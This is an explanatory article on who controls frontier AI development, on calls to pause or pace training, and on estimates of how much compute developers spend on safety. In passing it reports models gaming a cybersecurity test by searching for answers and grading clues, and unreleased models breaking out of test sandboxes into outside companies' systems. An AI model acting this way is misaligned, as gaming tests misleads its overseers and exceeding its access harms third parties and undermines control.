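# Democratic oversight of frontier AI and the argument that safety investment lags capability

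## Frontier AI and who decides how it is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers. Their executives largely decide how fast the models improve and how much effort goes into making them safe.

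Critics of that arrangement say that safety work is falling behind capability, meaning what the models can do. They also say that the public or its representatives should control the pace and conditions of development, however well the companies are doing. Opponents of outside control reply that it could be slow or open to abuse, and that rivals would not wait for it.

### Compute and what developers do with it

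Developers train a model on enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes compute, the computing power of specialized chips in data centers. Compute is expensive and physical, so outsiders can estimate it better than most other things about a developer. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI reports that its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

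Lawmakers can also use training compute to specify which models a law covers. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk". As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains, that class includes systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. This threshold is crude because it stays fixed as the frontier advances, so models that are no longer near the frontier can still exceed it.

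AI developers divide their chips among competing uses. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose categories for publicly reporting this split. Some compute serves customers, and a little runs classifiers that detect misuse. Another part goes to capability research, which is meant to make models able to do more. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and the internal use of existing models to help with both. The rest goes to research with little effect on capability, which would include most safety research, or sits idle.

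The available figures don't cover each of these categories separately. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. By these estimates, which Epoch AI calls "somewhat speculative", about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training. The $4.1 billion combines capability research with safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm.

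Safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it both safer and a better product. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, similarly would rather count some harmless work as capability work than let a company relabel capability work as safety. They also note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capability work, which would leave the company no incentive to shift compute towards safety. Any claim about how much a developer spends on safety therefore depends on the definition used.

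### Alignment and evaluation

Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult because developers shape a model's behavior by rewarding results during training rather than writing it out line by line, and a model can learn to get the reward in a way that nobody wanted. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes alignment as an unsolved technical problem even for simple programs. Its example is an OpenAI test from the summer of 2026, in which models given a set of cybersecurity challenges searched online for the answers and for clues to the grading instead of solving the problems directly. Interpretability, a related field, studies what happens inside a model as it produces its outputs.

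An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the subject, recommended that developers test in particular for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which roughly means whether people can keep the model doing what they want. Developers run most evaluations themselves. Some also allow testing by outside groups, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, an American nonprofit. A test that finds a dangerous ability is strong evidence that the model has it, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the ability is absent, since the testers may have failed to draw it out.

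### Five decisions and who takes them

Anthropic is the easiest developer for outsiders to describe because it had to explain its structure to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the company has five classes of common stock and put only one on sale. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article from October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, elects a majority of the board, which has a committee on safety and risk.

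On paper, the trust has more power over the board than the founders do. The public has no part in choosing the trustees, who pick their own successors. The pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), shortly before the share sale, that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

Executives decide whether to train a stronger model, within the limits of what their boards accept and what somebody will pay for. Funding is an important limit because cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI get theirs from parent companies, whose managers therefore have a say. Suppliers can also be investors. Google and Broadcom both supply Anthropic with computing, and Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that they bought about $10 billion and $1 billion of its shares,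 respectively, at the November sale. Government officials have a much smaller role. No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before a training run, though bills pending in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. Outsiders can see data centers being built and how much listed companies spend, but they generally cannot see what the next training run is for.

How much to spend on safety is even more of an internal matter. Anthropic, for example, keeps a dated public log of changes to its safety goals. On May 5, 2026, it recorded that one project, due to finish its first phase on May 15, would now take until September 30. The company had moved the resources to a different safety goal, which it thought would do more good. That may well have been the right decision, and publishing it went beyond what the law required. But nobody outside the company took part in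 the decision, and outsiders reading the log have little to check the reasoning against.

Developers use their models internally before releasing them to customers, and they decide for themselves when to start and with what safeguards. The public tends to learn of this late. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, covering the period to mid-July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with those filters off. It counts in Anthropic's favor that it disclosed this itself, but it did so afterward, when it was too late for outsiders to object in time.

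Release is the most visible of the five decisions, since anyone can see when a model goes on sale and developers usually publish test results alongside it, but the company still decides whether to release. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI said it would still release the model broadly, but would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. Officials do sometimes intervene at this stage, as when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026.

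The last decision is how far to let AI build its own successor, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. It may never come before a board as a single question, because researchers hand over a little more work each month as the models get better at it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, by its own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Specialists dispute how much this speeds up research. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that the company would also have given its researchers more compute to match their faster work. If specialists disagree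 this much about the best-documented developer, the public probably knows very little about what is happening at the others.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26% figure, acknowledges at the start of its case for new metrics that the world cannot currently see inside AI labs. The company proposes to report AI's part in research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it allocates compute. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its own risk staff. These steps are voluntary, and for now most of what outsiders know about all five decisions is what a developer has chosen to tell them.

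### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about frontier AI often mix together the speed of development, the share of effort that goes to safety, and the right to decide, though each requires different evidence. Whether development is too fast depends on how quickly capability is growing and how well researchers and institutions are keeping up. Whether safety gets too little depends on where money and compute go now and what more of them would achieve. Who has the right to decide is a question of legitimacy, which spending figures can't settle.

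A cancer patient who hopes AI will find new drugs may think the current pace is fine, or even too slow. She may still object to seven founders and a self-appointing trust having so much control over a technology that affects everyone, and want the public to have more say.

In *Democracy should have the keys*, Kornbluh (2026), a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, argues that the main issue is who holds power in an AI economy and whom they answer to. Kornbluh thinks people talk too much about how powerful the models are and how fast they are improving. MacCarthy and Beier also want public oversight, but regard the autumn's arguments about human extinction as a distraction.

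Greater safety investment and greater democratic oversight are also separate remedies. A developer could double its safety budget while its executives still answered to the same people, and an elected legislature with full control over the pace of development might vote to speed it up. Someone who wants both more caution and more democracy is betting that democracy will lead to caution, which has to be argued for separately.

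### Overseeing development and overseeing products

Most safety regulation applies to products. A carmaker can crash prototypes freely on its own test track, and the regulator mainly cares about the cars that reach the road. Early proposals for frontier AI similarly placed the main check before deployment. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed risk assessments and outside scrutiny, whose results would determine whether and how a developer deploys its model.

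MacCarthy and Beier argue that the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in this approach. Unreleased models under test at several developers broke into the computer systems of outside organizations. A rule that takes effect at release would not have applied, because the harm came from testing. The two also argue that the problem will last, because developers cannot be sure that a model will behave as intended or that a sandbox, the sealed environment in which they test it, will hold. If both safeguards can fail, the remaining option is to avoid the most dangerous experiments until control techniques improve. MacCarthy and Beier do not expect a company to do that alone while its rivals press ahead, so they want policymakers to oversee the development of research protocols.

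*Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the European think tank CFG, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Some future models may keep learning after release and so come to differ from the versions that passed testing. CFG therefore wants states to step in before potentially dangerous systems exist.

The summer's incidents clearly show that an unreleased model can harm third parties, so oversight cannot wait for a product. They are weaker evidence for slowing development down. MacCarthy and Beier themselves accept that better sandboxes might have contained the models, and Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense where it needed several. Those are failures of ordinary engineering care, and rules about containment would address them. The case for limiting the pace of development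 rests on the prediction that a sufficiently capable model will get out of the best sandbox anyone can build, which is a reasonable worry but not one the incidents establish.

Development is also harder to oversee. A product regulator can buy the product and test it, but someone overseeing development has to know that an experiment is under way inside a private company, understand it well enough to judge the danger, and have the authority to stop it. In the summer of 2026, that authority lay mostly with the developers. After its incidents, Anthropic itself chose to pause outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also decided when the internal tests would restart.

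## Calls to pause or slow the training of large models

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually AI developers have called for a halt or slowdown across the industry. These calls are much broader than Anthropic's halt to some of its cybersecurity evaluations in the summer of 2026, which was one company's decision about its own tests. The people making these calls often use the same words to mean different things.

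### What starts a halt and what ends it

A fixed-term pause starts and ends on agreed dates, regardless of what anyone learns in between. A conditional prohibition starts when a law or agreement takes effect and lasts until a stated condition is met, which may never happen. Under pacing, developers keep training stronger models, but more slowly, because they or a regulator think capability is advancing faster than safety work. Pacing ends if safety work catches up.

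These proposals differ largely in who has to make the case. When a six-month pause ends, training resumes unless the people who want more delay win the argument again. Under a conditional prohibition, developers have to persuade others that training should proceed. Pacing depends on continuing judgments about how fast is too fast, so it matters a great deal who makes them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a mixed design, a treaty that would let training go ahead by default but require audits of models above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

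### The six-month letter of March 2023

The best-known call is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter the nonprofit published a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange such a pause quickly.

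The signatories called for a pause of at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. Any system that followed the protocols was meant to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not specify what should happen if six months passed without such protocols. The pause was fixed-term on paper, but some of the reasoning behind it fits a ban that lasts until a safety standard is met.

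The letter also addressed who should make decisions about AI. After asking whether people should automate away all jobs or build minds that might eventually replace humans, the signatories wrote, "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Their position is somewhat awkward, because they first asked those same tech leaders to act and turned to elected governments only as a fallback.

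The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023 and later passed 30,000. Signatories included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Three research scientists at DeepMind, one of the labs that would have had to pause training, also signed.

Others refused to sign the letter or objected to it, for different reasons. Bill Gates did not sign because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter virtue signalling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt, because solving alignment might take decades.

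Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and others called the letter sensationalist, saying it played up a science-fiction future and drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. This is a fair criticism of the main demand, since stopping the training of models stronger than GPT-4 would have done nothing about GPT-4 or the weaker systems already in use. It is a little unfair to the rest of the text, because the signatories raised propaganda and job losses before superhuman minds, and their policy list included liability and ways to tell real from synthetic media.

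No pause followed. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so the company closest to the letter's limit might have agreed to a six-month pause with fairly little disruption. It released GPT-5 in August 2025. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said half a year after the letter that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said many of their leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause but felt trapped by competition. Politicians did start paying more attention, and Britain hosted the first AI safety summit that autumn. It is hard to tell how much of that the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were attracting wide attention at the same time.

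### A sentence about extinction

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The aim was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously.

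The statement does not specify who should act and contains no deadline or measure, which probably explains why Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were willing to sign it. Signing did not require them to change anything at work. More than 100 professors of AI also signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most-cited computer scientists.

Some critics suspected that the executives had signed for public relations or as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to control. Gebru again objected, this time to warnings about rogue AI from people who had put billions of dollars into building it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, replied that societies can manage present harms and extinction risk together. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government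 was looking at it very carefully.

The statement contained almost no request, but it put the heads of the leading developers on record as believing that their product might kill everyone. People who want a halt have been asking them ever since why they carry on.

### PauseAI's open-ended halt

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the protest movement PauseAI in May 2023 because he thought alignment research was lagging behind capability. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) is the most detailed of the calls for a pause or slowdown. PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nobody could then train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed.

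Under the proposal, a model counts as "more powerful" if it has more than 10¹² parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), if its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or if its developer expects its abilities to exceed GPT-4's. Developers would also need the agency's approval for every deployment and for training runs above a much lower size, for which PauseAI suggests one billion parameters. Inspectors would look for secret training by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, visiting data centers and encouraging whistleblowers. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start a pause immediately, but does not expect any of them to maintain one alone for long.

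The pause PauseAI proposes is a conditional ban on training large models. It would last until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI accepts that alignment may turn out to be unsolvable, in which case the ban would be permanent.

The second of the three tests would ban training above the same figure that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Any fixed threshold has the problem described in section 1, and it is worse here because models well past GPT-4 are now sold all over the world. A treaty that kept this wording would forbid developers from training systems weaker than the ones their customers already use. PauseAI also expects training to become so cheap that counting big data centers will no longer be enough. When that happens, it suggests restricting the publication of efficient training algorithms and even limiting progress in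 computer hardware. These measures demand much more than stopping a few companies' largest training runs, and someone could quite reasonably support the treaty but oppose them.

PauseAI members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023 and, a year later, in thirteen countries ahead of the AI summit in Seoul. Meindertsma regarded the declaration that governments signed at the British summit as a small first step, but the treaty he wants does not exist.

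### A ban on superintelligence with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Unlike the institute's earlier call for a six-month pause, it sets no time period. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

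The proposed ban on superintelligence is narrower than the pause in the 2023 letter but would last longer. Developers could keep training models stronger than today's, as long as those models fell short of superintelligence. The ban has no end date, and even if every expert agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still reject it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the press release for the statement, criticizes companies for going ahead without guardrails, oversight or "broad public consent".

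The statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus, or whether buy-in means a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a good opinion poll. Opponents add that a ban would be hard to enforce because no clear threshold separates superintelligence from very capable AI, and that it might push research underground. This vagueness is forgivable in a petition and surely helped to gather signatures, but a law would have to settle all of these questions.

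According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the letter, including five Nobel laureates, and they were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who served as Barack Obama's national security adviser; Prince Harry; and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute later counted more than 71,000 signatures.

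In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Neither bill has become law.

### The developers ask for a brake

Anthropic addressed the subject in its June 4, 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a critical analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, summarizes Anthropic's argument that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, and that capability could then grow faster than governments can respond. Anthropic concluded that leading labs in several countries should have a way to slow down or pause together, under the same conditions and with checks on compliance. It thought one lab stopping alone would achieve much less, since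 its competitors would pull ahead.

By its own account, Anthropic attached so many conditions, including the participation of both the United States and China, that it was asking for the option to stop training large models. Fudan University's title makes this request sound like a call to stop. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal".

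The reception was cool. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking government intervention to protect its own position. OpenAI had argued two days earlier that elected governments, rather than any single company, should determine the pace of development. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because its evidence came mostly from coding tools that people supervised. His objection is now somewhat dated, because by September Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development (see section 1), which is well beyond help with coding but still far from working alone.

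Observers also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale three days before the report and released two stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after it. The releases show that the company could publish the report without giving anything up, but they do not contradict it, because Anthropic had never offered to stop alone.

Staff at several developers followed in late July with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter whose one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world does not yet have the technical or governance tools to do this, and that competition deters companies and countries from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reported that the signatories included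 Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing mechanisms for pacing before the government gets involved.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed one of the summer's break-ins, in which two of its models got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, but the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the ability to slow down later, with a third party to confirm that everyone else was doing so too, and they were in a position to know whether the tools for this existed.

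### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Two developments had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm, no worse aligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

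His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

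Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. He did not specify a speed or say when pacing would end.

Altman and Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown within hours (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Altman promised in a post that OpenAI would take in evaluators with the same kind of access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). In 2023 Musk had asked labs run by others to stop for six months. He now ran a lab himself, and the slowdown he endorsed had no stated size.

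Some critics doubted the developers' motives. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, granted that the developers might be sincere, but noted that a slower pace would also suit them by giving them time to deal with the consequences of their models' rapid improvement. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may no longer be a good sales pitch. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's wish for an exemption from antitrust law, which generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, a ruse.

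A proposal to slow AI can be self-serving and still right, so the proposer's motives matter less to whether AI should slow down than to who should be in charge of slowing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. He argued that an industry in that position should not police itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary for his newsletter, Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. He also observed that Amodei's worries had not been enough to delay the share sale, which went ahead in November.

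Other critics thought the plan was too weak. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, but that the driver should stop the car.

The companies kept training large models. In late November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and rejected a halt outright, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He also quantified pacing for the first time. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to improve the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless, and revised his earlier figure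 of 50 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, whereas Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two". Amodei called the waiting period an experiment and a small first step.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Under its proposal, if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead.

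### Would a pause in 2023 have been any use?

In the September essay, Amodei writes that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from bacteria. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong.

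A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have done little for alignment research. If every lab had stopped and then carried on at the old speed, every later model would have arrived six months later. Researchers would have had six more months with GPT-4 but no more time with the models of 2026, which are the ones that misbehave in informative ways. The extra months would have been of little use if safety researchers lacked a capable model to study. The gain might have been smaller still if developers had stockpiled chips and ideas during the pause and then caught up.

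The signatories of 2023 proposed using the time for more than experiments on models. The Future of Life Institute wanted labs to agree on shared protocols audited by outside experts, and policymakers to set up regulators and a system for tracking compute. None of that requires a model that can deceive anyone. Finding out where the large clusters of chips are, or writing a law on who pays for damage, was about as feasible with GPT-4 as it is now. Legislatures and treaty negotiators also need time regardless of how capable models are, so six months in 2023 would have been as useful to them as six months today.

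The best evidence for this reply comes from Amodei's own side. When he and more than a thousand others in the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, they agreed that the tools for slowing down together did not yet exist. Those tools are similar to what the 2023 letter asked for, and people could have started on them three years earlier. In his essay, Amodei also counts more time for public deliberation about AI as a benefit of pacing, and that benefit did not depend on how capable the models were.

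Hindsight is also a problem. In March 2023 nobody knew that models would take about three years to become dangerous in the ways that Amodei describes. GPT-4 had surprised many people, and its successor might have been a much bigger jump. Some signatories wanted the pause as a precaution against such a jump, and the fact that it didn't happen doesn't mean they were wrong to want one.

The reply has a weak point too, because governments did not need a pause to start building these institutions. They had more than three years, and in July 2026 the employees still found the tools missing. An extra six months alone seems unlikely to have made the difference. A pause might still have helped by making labs work out how to check on one another, since the signatories wanted it to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. The industry now wants Washington's help with that problem,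 which would have been easier to tackle then. According to Josh You's figures in section 1, Anthropic now spends many times more on compute in a single quarter than it did in all of 2023, so it has far more to lose if it stops and a rival secretly does not.

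## How much goes into safety and how much into capability

A developer's safety share is the fraction of a stated resource, such as compute, money, staff or papers, that goes to safety research. Five days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published an estimate that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable breakdown, so comparisons between developers have to rely on weaker evidence, such as their published research.

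### Anthropic's 6%

The estimate covers one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic counted conservatively, excluding safety work that also made models more capable and the compute that runs its misuse classifiers. Including these would raise the share, but IT之家 doesn't report the size of either exclusion.

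The 6% is a share of research compute only, and Anthropic also uses a lot of compute to serve customers. If research still takes about 60% of the company's compute spending, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety research gets a little under 4% of the total.

One week is a small sample, and this one ended four days before Anthropic released its model Opus 5. The company may have been running more safety tests than usual or finishing expensive training, and either would have shifted the share. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate a slowdown.

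Press reports also disagree about what a second number in the disclosure measures. IT之家 reports that safety's share rises to about 12% if one counts only the research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research of all kinds used 12% of research compute. The 6% is therefore the safer figure to cite.

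Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to research, and 6% of the research compute went to safety, safety research used around $350 million of compute in those three months. Both percentages come from other periods, so the true amount could easily be half or double that.

Anthropic argues that the compute share does not measure its overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. This is a fair point, since a researcher can spend months studying the inner workings of a finished model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. But the argument gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. A safety team that relies on AI agents needs compute to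 do almost anything, so compute shares should become a better guide to effort over time.

Another advantage of compute is that outsiders can check it. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). It is much easier to check how many chips a company ran than what it used them for.

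### What to do with work that serves both purposes

Some of the most useful safety research has also made models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, grew largely out of alignment research. It later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. A developer and a critic could honestly disagree about whether to call that work safety research or product development.

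Suppose a company uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute for work that only improves safety and another 20 for work that improves both safety and capability. The safety share is 6% if none of the mixed work counts as safety, 16% if half of it does and 26% if all of it does. The figure of 20 is invented, but the example shows how much the share can change depending only on how the mixed work is counted.

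Under Dean and Larsen's proposed rule, all 20 units count as capability research. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has labeled as something else.

That strict rule suits pacing, where the main worry is that a company will hide capability research under another name. It is less suited to judging whether safety gets enough investment, because mixed work does make models safer and the rule counts none of it as safety. Anthropic's 6% figure is based on a similar rule, so it is best read as a low estimate of the effort that benefits safety.

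Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use, so that readers can judge whether the projects are labeled correctly. With additional auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, that would be accurate enough to confirm a large cut in capability research, but not a safety share of only a few percent.

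### Shares of published research

Before Anthropic's disclosure, people mostly cited safety's share of AI publications. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors, estimated that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. The newest such figure appears to be from 2025, when the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, put safety at about 2% of AI articles from 2018 to 2023.

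These percentages cover the whole academic field, including a great deal of work on things like reading medical scans and recommending products. Most of those papers have nothing to do with frontier models and don't need a matching safety paper, so a low share of safety papers is weak evidence about frontier developers. The data also stop in 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, up to the end of 2025. Using only the titles, a Gemini model assigned each item a probability of being about safety, capability or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probabilities to yes or no and estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. OpenAI's share rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Anthropic's fell clearly,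 which surprised Finke, since Anthropic has a reputation as the safety-minded company.

There are good reasons to doubt that surprising result. A reader of Finke's post pointed out in a comment that many of Anthropic's safety articles appear only on a separate alignment site, which the collection missed. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's capability staff may have started publishing more without any change in the underlying effort. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlap or nearly do.

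The comparison with DeepMind has a different problem, because DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers its safety share. Probably the most damaging objection, raised in another comment, is that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable but publish safety work more freely. A developer that kept all its capability research secret and published one safety paper would have a safety share of 100%. Finke acknowledges much of this and describes the study as an accurate measurement with a doubtful connection to what people care about.

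### People and grants

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. McAleese listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety, so the totals depend on which organizations he knew of and whom he counted. For example, an engineer who spends half her time testing models for dangerous abilities may be counted as a full-time safety worker or not counted at all.

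Calculating the share of staff who work on safety also requires knowing how many employees do capability research, which developers do not usually disclose. Even an exact count would be less informative than it used to be. If Claude leads a quarter of a company's research, two teams of 50 people can get very different amounts done, depending on how much compute each has.

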